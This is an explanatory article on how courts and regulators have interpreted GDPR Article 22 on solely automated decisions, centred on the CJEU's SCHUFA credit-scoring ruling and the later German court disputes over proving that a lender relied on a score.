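# How courts and regulators resolved the rules on automated decisions in data protection law

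## What the rule says and which words it left open

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. The European Union's main instrument is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which has applied since May 2018. Most of its provisions concern the handling of data, such as the grounds on which an organisation may collect them, how long it may keep them and whom it must tell. Article 22 covers decisions about people that a machine makes alone. The legislators left several terms in its four short paragraphs undefined, and courts and regulators have been working out what those terms mean ever since.

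A woman applies for a €5,000 loan on a bank's website. The bank's software sends her details to a credit agency, which returns a score, computed from personal data, that predicts how likely she is to repay. The software compares the score with a cut-off and turns her down within seconds, without anyone at the bank looking at her application.

### The text of Article 22

Under the GDPR, the woman is the "data subject", and an organisation that decides why and how to process her data is a "controller", which bears the legal duties. Paragraph 1 gives her a right not to face decisions "based solely on automated processing", which includes profiling, when they either produce "legal effects" for her or affect her "similarly significantly". If any of these elements is missing, Article 22 does not apply, but the rest of the GDPR still does. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate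 or predict something about a person, such as her health, reliability or economic situation. The credit agency's score is an example of profiling.

Paragraph 2 lifts the rule in three situations: the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. A controller that relies on contract or consent must provide safeguards under paragraph 3, including at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express one's point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the decision must itself contain suitable safeguards, but paragraph 3 does not specify them. Under paragraph 4, an automated decision may use sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and in both cases only with safeguards.

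The bank would probably rely on the contract exception and argue that it cannot offer instant loans to many customers without letting software decide. It is debatable whether this makes the automated decision "necessary", since a clerk could have handled the same application by the next afternoon. Even if the exception applies, the woman can demand that a person look at her case.

A person can use these protections only if she knows the decision was automated, and other articles of the GDPR require the controller to tell her. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from her, Article 14 when it gets the data from another source, and Article 15 when she asks what it holds on her. All three require the controller to disclose that automated decision-making exists, and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and envisaged consequences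 for her (Articles 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h)). Recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, also mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help judges interpret a regulation but create no duties by themselves, and Article 22 does not repeat the phrase.

### Forty years of drafts

The idea of restricting automated decisions came from France. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, traced it to the scandal over SAFARI, a government plan to connect the state's files on every citizen through a single identifier. The government's 1976 bill would have barred courts and public authorities from judging human behaviour by automated processing alone. Parliament extended the ban to private decisions before passing the data protection act in 1978. The act was stricter for judges, who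 could not base a ruling even partly on an automated profile. The parliamentary report warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer" when most such systems did not yet exist.

The European Commission adopted the French model in 1990, when it proposed a Community-wide data protection law. It worried that institutions would judge people by their "data shadow" and that officials would defer to a machine's output because it looked objective. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) reports that in 1992 the Commission saw no difficulty with a bank granting loans on a score alone. If the score was negative, it suggested, the bank might delay its answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

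Article 15 of the European Union's Data Protection Directive (*Directive 95/46/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 1995) covered decisions with legal or significant effects that were based solely on automated processing, but only if the processing was meant to evaluate "certain personal aspects" of someone, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. Its contract exception was generous to lenders because a decision that gave the applicant what she had asked for needed no safeguards.

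People seldom took Article 15 to court, and Bygrave's analysis helps explain why. He counted four conditions that all had to hold, and compared the provision to a house of cards because it fell if a controller removed any one of them. Official guidance was scarce, and in 2000 fully automated decisions still seemed far from common. A directive, unlike a regulation, also works through national legislation, and the national versions differed. Belgium wrote a prohibition, while Norway gave people a right that they had to exercise. On Bygrave's reading, even a person who objected successfully could only make the controller review its criteria critically, not change them.

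Those who did sue tended to lose over the word "solely". Bygrave observed in a later chapter, *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, that the few courts to consider Article 15 or its successor had mostly found that the system before them was not fully automated. His examples include a 2014 German ruling on credit scoring and a 2020 Dutch ruling on a digital questionnaire for gun licence applicants.

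In 2014, during the drafting of the GDPR, the European Parliament proposed that profiling with legal or significant effects should not rest "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. The compromise with the member states dropped "predominantly". It also widened the rule by dropping the old directive's condition about evaluating personal aspects, and it added an exception for explicit consent. The contract exception now applied only if the decision was necessary for the contract, and the binding text now included a right to human intervention. Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, judged the new article stronger on its face than the old one but doubted that it would change much in practice.

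### The regulators' guidelines of 2018

Before any court had ruled on the new article, the national regulators set out their own reading of it through the Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body in which they sat together under the 1995 Directive. The Working Party finalised its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) in February 2018. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, endorsed them on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The guidelines do not bind judges, but they showed companies how the regulators who could fine them interpreted the article.

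The passage on human involvement has mattered most. The regulators wrote that a controller cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", and that an employee who routinely applies the system's output without influencing the result does not count. Oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. Controllers should also use the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing to record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

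The Working Party's guidelines illustrate the boundary with an online loan. Article 22 applies if an algorithm decides whether to lend and the answer goes straight to the applicant with no prior and meaningful human assessment, but not if a person decides after looking at an automatically produced profile. Most real lending falls between these two cases, and the guidelines set no minimum review time per file and no share of automated outcomes that a genuine reviewer would be expected to overturn.

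### Where the loan refusal tests the wording

The credit agency produced the woman's score and the bank rejected her application, and it is not obvious which of them made the decision. Bygrave argued in 2000 for a broad reading of "decision", under which calling something mere advice would not take it outside the rule. But he also thought that a decision must bind its maker to some degree, so that the maker is likely to act on it. A credit agency does not act on the scores it sells. The Working Party placed the Article 22 duties on the company that uses a profile to make a decision, but added in brackets that they might also apply to the supplier of the profile. This matters to the applicant because the agency knows how it produced the score, while the bank may know only the score.

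A bank may have a clerk who sees the score before an application is refused and can overrule it, but almost never does. Under the 2018 guidelines, her formal power is not enough if she has no actual influence on the results. The bank could reply that legislators considered the word "predominantly" and left it out, so perhaps they did not mean to cover mostly automated decisions. Neither argument settles how often a clerk must overrule the score, or how much she must know about the machine that produced it, for her involvement to take the decision outside Article 22.

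Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. The answer is less clear if the software offers €3,000 instead of the full sum, or the full sum at a high rate of interest. The Working Party thought that decisions on eligibility for credit could qualify, and that personalised prices could too if they were high enough to shut someone out. Djeffal found that commentators disagree about whether only harmful effects count. An applicant may also be harmed without noticing. Bygrave described one who is content with her loan, unaware that the program ignored facts that would have earned her a larger one on better terms.

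The rule also leaves open what the bank must tell the applicant. "Meaningful information about the logic involved" could mean a paragraph on how credit scoring works in general, a list of the factors with their weights, or the reasons this applicant fell below the cut-off. Credit agencies regard their formulas as trade secrets. Recital 63 acknowledges that interest but does not let a controller use it to refuse all information. Scholars disagreed for years over whether these provisions create a right to an explanation of an individual decision. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, took up the question in 2025.

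Article 22 could also be read as either a right that people must invoke or a ban. If it is a right, the bank may run its software on everyone and deal with the few who object. If it is a ban, the bank breaks the law with the first applicant, even if she never complains, unless one of the exceptions applies. The Working Party read it as a ban, pointing out that recital 71 lists the cases in which such decisions "should be allowed", which implies that in other cases they are not. Bygrave thought it was better read as a right that people exercise at their own discretion, which he said fitted the wording of paragraph 1, the GDPR's legislative history and its other provisions. Djeffal pointed out that a controller runs much less risk if enforcement depends on individuals coming forward, and may gamble that they won't. The Court has since sided with the regulators, holding in 2023 that Article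 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, as the legal information service DataGuidance reported.

### How a dispute travels

The woman can sue the bank directly under Article 79 of the GDPR. She can also complain under Article 77 to a data protection authority, the national regulator that enforces the GDPR, which costs less than suing. She can do so in the country where she lives or works or where the breach occurred. The authority can investigate, order the bank to change or stop its processing, and fine it. Article 83 caps fines for breaches of people's rights, including breaches of Article 22 and the duties to inform, at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding year, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €20 million for a lender that turns over €100 million a year, and €200 million for one that turns over €5 billion.

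The GDPR has a "one-stop shop" for companies that serve customers in several countries. If a bank has its headquarters in Dublin and a customer in Lyon complains to the French authority, the Irish authority runs the case as lead authority because the bank's main establishment is in Ireland. It sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they object and the lead authority does not accept the objections, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute by a binding vote.

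This has been slow. The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*, attributed much of the delay to differences in national procedure. The EU has responded with a regulation that harmonises how cross-border complaints are handled, but it applies only from 2 April 2027, according to a briefing by another Irish firm, Arthur Cox (2025).

Whoever loses before an authority can go to a national court. A company may challenge its fine there, and a complainant may challenge the authority's refusal to act. The Court of Justice stressed in 2023 that the national court must be able to review the authority's binding decisions in full, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that two data processing practices by credit information agencies*.

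If the outcome of a case depends on what a phrase in the GDPR means, the national court can pause the case and ask the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to interpret it. This is called a preliminary reference. The CJEU leaves the national court to decide the case, but its interpretation also binds other courts across the EU that face a similar issue, as a CJEU press release explains.

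*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) was the first case on Article 22 to reach the CJEU. The defendant was the German state of Hesse, because the applicant was challenging its data protection authority. The credit agency SCHUFA took part only as an intervener. The administrative court in Wiesbaden referred its questions on 1 October 2021, and the CJEU answered more than two years later, on 7 December 2023. The case then had to go back to Wiesbaden for a decision.

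## The SCHUFA ruling: when a credit score is itself a decision

In Case C-634/21, a woman identified as OQ applied for a loan. The lender refused after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German company that sells businesses assessments of whether consumers will pay. SCHUFA scores a person by grouping them with people who have comparable characteristics and assuming they will behave as those people did. OQ asked SCHUFA what it had stored about her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong.

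SCHUFA told her in July 2018 that her score was 85.96%, according to the order that sent the case to the CJEU, the Verwaltungsgericht Wiesbaden's *Verzoek om een prejudiciële beslissing* (2021). If the score is read literally as a probability of repayment, she had about a one in seven chance of defaulting. In two letters that August, the company explained its method in general terms but would not say which facts about her it had used or how much each one counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. The CJEU examined this kind of claim more closely in a later case.

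OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner in October 2018. In June 2020 the commissioner declined to act, reasoning that scoring had to comply with paragraph 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, that SCHUFA's usually did, and that nothing suggested otherwise here. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which first had to decide which rules applied to SCHUFA. If producing a score is an automated decision, the company needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2) of the GDPR; otherwise, only the GDPR's general rules on processing apply.

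SCHUFA asked the CJEU to dismiss the reference, arguing among other things that it had given OQ enough information and had already erased the disputed score. The CJEU replied that it presumes a national court's questions to be relevant, and it answered them.

### The case for SCHUFA

SCHUFA's defence was that it only supplied information. It made no recommendation for or against a contract, and its customers took the decisions.

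The wording of the GDPR supports this defence better than the outcome suggests. The Verwaltungsgericht Wiesbaden gave the fullest statement of the defence, although it rejected it, and acknowledged that lawyers generally understood Article 22 not to apply directly to credit agencies. The article concerns a decision "based" on processing, which implies that the processing comes before the decision. Recital 71 gives the refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision, and includes profiling in "such processing". On this reading, SCHUFA only profiles people, and the bank makes the decision. The legislators would then have seen the danger in profiling but chosen to regulate the final decision and put the burden on whoever makes it.

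The Hesse commissioner also drew an analogy with the EU treaties, in which a "decision" is a formal act that binds those to whom it applies. In *Conclusions de l'avocat général M. Priit Pikamäe*, the Court's Advocate General, Pikamäe (2023), accepted that a decision must have some binding force, since otherwise it would be a mere recommendation. But he rejected the analogy, which implied that only public bodies take decisions. A private lender's refusal can restrict a person's freedom as seriously as a public body's decision can.

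### How a number became a decision

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) examines the three conditions of Article 22(1) in turn, starting with whether there is a decision.

The Court read "decision" broadly, partly because Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect someone without changing her legal position, and partly because recital 71 provides that a decision "may include a measure". It concluded that the term was broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. This did not establish that OQ's score was itself a decision.

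The Court dealt with the word "solely" in one paragraph. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had described it as automated in its question. The judges therefore looked for human involvement in producing the score, not in the bank's refusal. Earlier claimants had tended to lose on this word because someone had looked at their file. Once the score counts as the decision, a clerk's review at the bank no longer prevents it from being solely automated. The review matters only to the condition about effects, because the more independently the clerk judges the application, the less the score determines what happens to the applicant.

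The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. It reasoned that such a score affects the applicant at least significantly, and that producing it is itself a decision where it plays a "determining role" in granting credit. The Court's formal answer, worded slightly differently, is that a credit agency's automated scoring falls under Article 22 where a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person.

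"Draws strongly" may sound like a lower bar than the judges intended. The case was heard in German, and the German term, *maßgeblich*, is closer to "decisively". The French version of the Wiesbaden court's question uses *de manière déterminante*. A bank that gives the score some weight alongside income, savings and an interview probably doesn't "draw strongly" on it, but the exact threshold is unclear. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, an analysis for the think tank Centrum für Europäische Politik, pointed out that the Court had not set one and predicted more litigation to establish it.

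The legislators had dropped the word "predominantly" from the draft. The Court did not discuss that history, but its test brings some predominantly automated refusals back within Article 22, at least when an outside agency supplies the score. It is less clear whether Article 22 applies when a bank computes its own scores and its clerks nearly always follow them, because part of the Court's reasoning depends on three parties being involved.

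### The Advocate General's stricter version

An Advocate General proposes a solution to the Court before the judges deliberate, and they are free to ignore it. Advocate General Pikamäe delivered his opinion on 16 March 2023 and reached the same result on narrower grounds.

Pikamäe treated profiling, scoring and the final lending decision as stages of one procedure. Article 22 allows a bank to carry out every stage itself or contract some out. He focused on whether the score predetermines the bank's decision. Because the article contains the word "solely", he thought the automated score had to be the only element justifying how the bank treats the applicant. A person could still take part, provided they did not influence the causal link between score and outcome. For Article 22 to apply, the bank's rules and practices should generally leave it no discretion. He regarded this as a question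 of fact for national courts, though on the Wiesbaden court's account he considered the bank's refusal a formality.

In the English version of the CJEU's press release, *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-634/21* (2023), the Advocate General's proposed answer applied where the lender draws strongly on the score "in accordance with consistent practice". The judges left those words out and did not adopt his view that the score must be the only element. An applicant can therefore argue that the bank relied on the score in her case without first proving how it treats other applicants, although its general practice will often be the best evidence she can get. The Court did not explain the omission, so it would be unwise to rely on it too heavily.

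### If neither the agency nor the bank can explain

The wording left the Court with a choice, and it rejected SCHUFA's reading largely because of the consequences. Under that reading, if the woman with the €5,000 application asked the agency how it arrived at her score, the agency could correctly answer that it had taken no automated decision. It would then owe her only ordinary access to her data, not the "meaningful information about the logic involved" required by Article 15(1)(h). If she asked the bank instead, it could correctly answer that it had taken the decision but had bought the score and did not know how the agency calculated it. Neither answer would tell her how she got her score.

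The CJEU saw a risk of circumvention and a "lacuna in legal protection" if scoring counted only as preparation for a decision. Scoring would then fall outside the exceptions and safeguards in Article 22(2) to (4), even though it is automated and weighs heavily on the applicant.

Pikamäe had argued that a bank that cannot check the score cannot properly review a refusal when the applicant contests it. Usually only the agency can correct inaccurate data or erase data it should not have, he noted, and one bad score may affect a person's applications to many lenders. He called the agency's calculation the "source" of any harm and argued that an applicant should not suffer because two businesses have divided the work between them. The Verwaltungsgericht Wiesbaden had thought that the general right to object to profiling, in Article 21, would not fill the gap, since people typically discover that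 an agency has scored them only after a lender has turned them down.

These arguments are persuasive about the problem, but the Court's solution covers only cases where the lender draws strongly on the score. On this reasoning, an applicant whose score was one of four serious considerations still cannot use Article 15(1)(h) against the agency, and her bank knows no more about the calculation than before. Because Article 15(1)(h) requires meaningful information "at least" in cases covered by Article 22, a court might have used that phrase to require explanations of influential profiling generally, without calling the profile a decision. But this would have given OQ only an explanation, whereas Article 22 also restricts when the agency may score her at all.

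The Court left open whether the bank's refusal can also be an automated decision, so the ruling does not exempt the bank. It observed that even if the refusal were such a decision, the bank generally could not explain the score.

### A ban that nobody has to invoke

Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject" to certain decisions. The Verwaltungsgericht Wiesbaden conceded that this looks like a right a person must exercise, but it was convinced that the article contained a ban. The CJEU agreed in a few lines, holding that Article 22(1) lays down "a prohibition in principle", which a controller can infringe even if the person affected never raises the point.

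The Court referred to Pikamäe, who, like the Working Party, inferred a ban from the list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The exception for explicit consent also supports this reading. If a person's silence were enough to allow an automated decision, a bank would have no reason to ask for her consent. The ordinary meaning of "right" and the legislative history on which Bygrave had relied weigh against a ban, but the judges did not discuss either at length.

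A scoring agency must therefore identify an exception before it produces the first score on which a lender will draw strongly, and a data protection authority can intervene without waiting for a complaint.

### Paragraph 31 goes back to Wiesbaden

SCHUFA could still win if an exception applied. The Wiesbaden court thought the only possible exception was Article 22(2)(b), which allows automated decisions that national law authorises, and that the only German law that might qualify was paragraph 31.

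That paragraph permits the use of a score in deciding on a contract if, among other conditions, the underlying data are demonstrably relevant under a scientifically recognised statistical method and include more than addresses. It also limits which unpaid debts may count. A debt qualifies if, for example, a court has confirmed it or the debtor has expressly acknowledged it.

Paragraph 31 regulates the *use* of scores, but the CJEU had just held that the decision lies in *producing* them, so the German rule may authorise the wrong act. Pikamäe saw a further mismatch, because paragraph 31 also covers decisions in which humans take part, while the exception in Article 22 concerns only automated ones. He also observed that the German legislature had not identified which GDPR provision empowered it to legislate. He concluded that Article 22(2)(b) could not support the rule.

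The judges left the matter to the German courts, whose task it is to interpret German law, but they narrowed the grounds on which paragraph 31 could be upheld. A national law that authorises automated decisions must give people at least the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to challenge the decision, none of which paragraph 31 itself grants. Such a law must also require suitable statistical methods and measures to limit errors and prevent discrimination. And a member state may not fix in advance the outcome of the balancing exercise that the GDPR requires when a company relies on its "legitimate interests" to process data.

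The Wiesbaden court thus had to determine whether paragraph 31 authorised automated decisions and, if it did, whether it met these conditions and the GDPR's general principles. The CJEU noted that if paragraph 31 failed, SCHUFA would be acting without a legal basis and automatically breaching the ban. The Wiesbaden court had also asked whether the GDPR prevented Germany from setting its own conditions for the use of scores. The CJEU did not answer that question because it arose only if scoring was not a decision.

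Hoffmann expected the Wiesbaden court to stand by its doubts and thought the other exceptions would not help much. She read the contract exception as requiring a contract between the applicant and the controller, and SCHUFA is not a party to the loan. The English text refers to a contract with "a data controller", which leaves room to argue that the bank's contract is enough. Consent has to be free, and it is not if the bank will lend only to people who agree to scoring. In February 2024 the law firm Schürmann Rosenthal Dreyer (2024) still listed the final ruling from Wiesbaden as outstanding.

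### Duties that depend on someone else's conduct

Under the Court's test, SCHUFA can calculate the same score by the same method for two banks and make an automated decision for only one of them, depending on what each bank's staff do afterwards. Hoffmann objected that agencies no longer control whether their business is lawful. She found it strange that the ban applies when their customers think so highly of the product that they rely on it completely.

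In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot welcomed the result but saw a timing problem. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to tell people about automated decision-making before it processes their data, but at that point an agency may not yet know how a customer will use the score. Scores also circulate beyond lending, in housing, employment and insurance.

The agency has some control over how lenders use its scores, since it chooses its customers and writes the contracts. It also knows that lenders buy scores in order to turn some people down. The law firm TLT expected agencies to ask lenders for assurances that they do not draw strongly on the scores, and Hoffmann thought agencies might forbid lenders by contract from doing so. Such a clause would reassure the agency somewhat, but it would prove little about how a lender made a particular refusal. If a bank's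 clerks still reject everyone below the cut-off, the score is decisive despite the contract.

Genicot suggested treating every credit agency score as a decision. He pointed to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which makes agencies disclose a consumer's score and the main factors that lowered it, no matter how anyone later uses the score. His approach would be simpler for agencies and applicants, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 22, because a score that no lender consults does not obviously affect anyone significantly. Pikamäe came closest to supporting the idea when he wrote that a negative score could by itself stigmatise a person, but he still made its status as a decision depend on how much importance the bank attaches to it.

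Hoffmann reports that some German commentators called the ruling a Pyrrhic victory for consumers, because lenders would go back to demanding payslips and contracts would take longer. People with good scores may well lose some convenience. But, as Hoffmann replied, people with bad scores gain a chance to show by other means that they can pay, and to do so before a refusal instead of afterwards.

### A finding the Court took as given

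The ruling depends on the finding that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", and the evidence for that finding is thin. The Verwaltungsgericht Wiesbaden based it on the experience of data protection supervisors. It gave no refusal rates and did not describe how OQ's own lender handled her application. It limited the finding to consumer loans, and to low scores because a bank may refuse someone with a good score for lack of security. The CJEU repeated the finding without testing it. It inferred the bank's reliance on the score partly from the wording of the question, in which the Wiesbaden court had already assumed that reliance.

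The reasoning also has a gap, because a low score and a refusal can go together without one causing the other. If an applicant has three unpaid debts, a careful clerk who never saw the score might also refuse the loan. And a score is "insufficient" only in relation to a cut-off, which the lender may have chosen. The Wiesbaden court partly addressed causation when it said that banks refuse people with low scores even if the investment they want to finance otherwise looks sound. That suggests the score outweighs other evidence, but again the order contains no cases to show it.

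The best reply is that establishing the facts was the national court's task, so the judges in Luxembourg were not supposed to investigate German banking themselves. Their answer is conditional for the same reason. CIPL (2024), a data policy think tank, summarised the ruling as making SCHUFA a decision-maker. The ruling did so only on the facts reported by the Wiesbaden court, and another court with better evidence could find that a particular lender does not draw strongly on the score.

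SCHUFA immediately announced that its scores were important to customers but as a rule "not solely decisive" (*nicht allein entscheidend*), so the great majority could keep their procedures unchanged, Hoffmann reports. That may be true of many lenders, but a bank's use of a score can meet the Court's test even if the score is not the only factor. Claimants, however, cannot treat the Wiesbaden finding as proof about every lender. In February 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Munich took the view that courts must examine reliance on a score case by case, and that Article 22 therefore gives no general right to stop an agency from scoring, according to the text published by Gesetze Bayern (2025).

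## How national courts and regulators applied the SCHUFA test to credit

After the SCHUFA ruling, a person can use Article 22 against a credit agency only if she establishes that a lender drew strongly on her score, and she seldom has the means to do so. The lender knows how it handled her application but may give no reasons in its refusal letter, and the agency knows which score it sent but not necessarily what the lender did with it. German courts disagreed on how to handle this, and the Federal Court of Justice settled part of the dispute only in October 2026. The administrative court in Wiesbaden might have offered guidance earlier, but it had still not issued its final judgment in OQ's case about two years after the CJEU answered its questions, according to PayTechLaw's survey of the German rulings, *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*.

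### German courts divide over proof

Civil claims against SCHUFA start in the regional courts (*Landgericht*, LG), and several courts sided with the claimant. The headnotes to LG Bamberg's *Immaterieller Schadensersatzanspruch infolge der Mitteilung eines automatisiert berechneten Bonitätsscores* (2025) describe the score as an essential criterion in business decisions by lenders and others. The court inferred this from the score's commercial use and from letters from banks, though it accepted that a lender might also have other reasons for its decision. It barred SCHUFA from producing and passing on the claimant's score solely by automated means, and awarded €1,000 in damages.

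A month later, on 29 April 2025, LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) turned the same idea into a presumption. If a business pays for a credit agency's services, the court presumes that the score decisively influenced what the business did, unless the agency rebuts this. SCHUFA failed to do so. The judges thought it highly unusual for automated mass-market businesses to accept a customer with a bad SCHUFA result, although they allowed that other factors might count for more in large loans. They awarded €3,000 for several breaches together, so the amount for the automated decision alone is unclear.

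A bank's payment for credit scores is weak evidence that the scores decisively influence its lending decisions. Banks also pay for property valuations and economic forecasts, and this does not show that they follow them blindly. The claimant in Bayreuth had stronger evidence, namely proof of specific loan refusals, some of which mentioned the score.

The regional court in Leipzig (case 07 O 2658/23) required even less, reading the CJEU as asking only for an abstract risk that a score would be decisive. A claimant therefore need not have applied for anything. The court prohibited SCHUFA from calculating and forwarding the claimant's score automatically. Its reading came close to Genicot's proposal to treat every credit agency score as a decision. IamExpat's *Consumers can’t be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports that a regional court in Bremen awarded €1,000 to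 a man who had been unable to rent a home or obtain insurance because of his score.

SCHUFA announced that it would appeal against the Bamberg, Bayreuth and Leipzig judgments. It had reason to be hopeful, because the higher regional courts (*Oberlandesgericht*, OLG), which hear such appeals, had been rejecting similar claims. Munich was an early example, insisting in February 2025 that each case be examined individually. In June the OLG Nürnberg (2025) placed the burden of proof on the claimant and refused to ease it. German judges can require a defendant to explain facts that the other side has no way of knowing, but the Nuremberg court held that credit agencies have no such duty here. Its order, published as *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), also directly contradicts the Leipzig judgment by holding that a mere possibility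 or abstract danger of influence is not enough.

The OLG München (2025) likewise held in July that a claimant must show concretely that a contract partner's decision in his own case rested at least decisively on the score. Another appeal court notice from that period, *Kein Anspruch auf Unterlassung der Erstellung automatisiert verarbeiteter Scorewerte* (2025), deals with the extreme case of a score that the agency computes but shows to no one. Such a score has no effect on the person, so Article 22 gives no right to stop the agency from computing it. This follows from the CJEU's test, and the Leipzig court's reliance on an abstract risk is hard to reconcile with that test.

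The appeal courts also argued that courts should not presume the score alone decided an application, because German rules on consumer loans require lenders to consider income, collateral and assets as well. But this duty does not show that a particular lender considered them. If a bank's software first rejects everyone below a cut-off score, the bank may never look at their income. PayTechLaw adds that lawyers dispute how strictly these rules bind lenders, especially for very small loans and "buy now, pay later" offers. The rules also do not cover phone contracts or flats, for which businesses use scores too.

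The Nuremberg court also set a strict test for the effect on the person. The contract must concern an area relevant to how she conducts her life, and she must be unable to get the service on the market even on clearly worse terms. An applicant for a €5,000 loan who finds another lender at twice the interest rate would apparently fail the second part. The CJEU had not asked whether OQ could have borrowed elsewhere.

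### A prompt refusal as evidence

Four cases reached the Federal Court of Justice (*Bundesgerichtshof*, BGH) in Karlsruhe, and the parties settled a fifth beforehand. The claimants wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at their scores and to recover their lawyers' fees, but none sought to stop SCHUFA from scoring. In 2023, SCHUFA had already sent them tables showing their scores, rating levels and probabilities of payment, as well as the types of data it had used and the default risk attached to each (Schebitz 2026, *SCHUFA-Auskunft*). The regional courts dismissed the claims. The higher regional court in Dresden partly reversed those rulings and ordered SCHUFA to provide more information.

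On 21 October 2026 the BGH set aside the Dresden judgments where they went against SCHUFA and sent the four cases back to Dresden for a new hearing. The court there had not properly examined whether there was any automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and without one SCHUFA does not owe the further explanation (Bergmann 2026, *SCHUFA-Score*).

SCHUFA celebrated the BGH's ruling, but the ruling also made such cases much easier to prove. If a claimant shows that SCHUFA sent her score to a business and that the business turned her down shortly afterwards, the court presumes that the score was decisive. For example, a person who is refused a phone contract shortly after a credit check does not have to show how heavily the phone company weighed the score.

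The lawyer Beata Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, calls this the "lightning and thunder" rule and says that it reverses the burden of proof. Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, is more cautious and says that the burden stays with the consumer but that the court has set a low threshold. The difference matters if SCHUFA produces some evidence that the lender had another reason. Under a true reversal, SCHUFA loses unless it convinces the court. If the burden stays with the consumer, SCHUFA may only need to cast real doubt on the presumption, and the consumer then has to prove her case in full.

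The German courts therefore disagreed about who loses the case if nobody in court knows how the lender used the score.

| Court | What the claimant has to show | Who loses if the lender's practice stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Leipzig | An abstract risk that the score will be decisive | SCHUFA |
| Bayreuth | That a business paid for the score | SCHUFA |
| Nuremberg and Munich | That the score decided this claimant's case | The claimant |
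| Federal Court of Justice | That SCHUFA sent a score and a refusal followed promptly | SCHUFA, at least until it can shake the presumption |

The BGH's version is the most sensible of these. It ties the claim to a real refusal, as the CJEU's test requires, without requiring claimants to produce documents that only the lender holds. A short interval between score and refusal is evidence of how the lender worked, because a clerk needs time to weigh income, savings and employment. But this evidence is imperfect, since software can also check income in a second, and a slow refusal may still rest entirely on the score. The rulings concern the right to information. The presumption ought to help with injunctions and damages too, because they depend on the same concept of an automated decision, but the claimants in Karlsruhe had not asked for either.

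Hubrig objects to the other half of the result, that a person who only wants to know how the system scores her cannot demand the details until she has been refused a loan or a flat. In her view, this reduces the right to information to a way of limiting damage afterwards. The objection has some force, since an applicant who could see the weighting in advance might correct a mistake before it led to a refusal. But it applies as much to the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling as to the decision of the judges in Karlsruhe.

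Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (VwGH) faced a similar dispute in June 2026. A company asked whether the right to information requires a concrete decision, or whether it is enough that the company might have contributed to one "somehow, somewhere, sometime". The court referred to the SCHUFA test, which is whether the profiling decisively guides a third party (VwGH, 2026).

How much SCHUFA must explain remains open. *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026) reports that the BGH found the 2023 letters insufficient if the claimants do have a right to a fuller explanation, and left the court in Dresden to decide how much more SCHUFA must explain. The claimants may also reword requests that were too vague.

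### What refusal rates could prove

A party could use the lender's own figures to support or rebut the presumption. The example of an invented lender, Beispielbank, shows what better evidence than the Wiesbaden court's might look like and how a refusal rate can mislead.

Suppose 1,000 people who apply to Beispielbank for a loan have scores below its cut-off, and the bank refuses 970 of them. This 97% refusal rate does not by itself show that the scores were decisive. Suppose also that 960 of the 1,000 earn too little to meet the bank's affordability rules. The bank would have refused them whatever their scores. It refused only 10 of the other 40, who could afford the loan, and lent to the remaining 30 despite their low scores.

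In a variation of this example, 400 of the 1,000 low scorers meet the affordability rules, and the bank refuses 370 of them, or 92.5%. It refuses only 5% of applicants with similar finances and better scores. The bank also refuses the other 600 low scorers, so its overall refusal rate for low scorers is still 97%, but now hundreds of those refused could have borrowed if not for their scores.

Comparing applicants who score just above the cut-off with those who score just below it would give even clearer evidence, because the two groups should have much the same incomes and debts. If Beispielbank refuses 10% of those just above and 95% of those just below, it is difficult to explain the difference by anything except the score. This holds even if a clerk can overrule the software, provided the figures include every case in which she did.

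Such statistics describe a lender's general practice, and an individual case may still be an exception. Applicants do not have them, but a data protection authority can demand them from the bank, and SCHUFA could ask the lenders that buy its scores for them if it wants to rebut the BGH's presumption. A lender may be reluctant to help, because figures showing that the score was not decisive could expose its own refusals to challenge. If no person looked at the file either, the bank's software made the decision.

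### An energy contract refused within a minute

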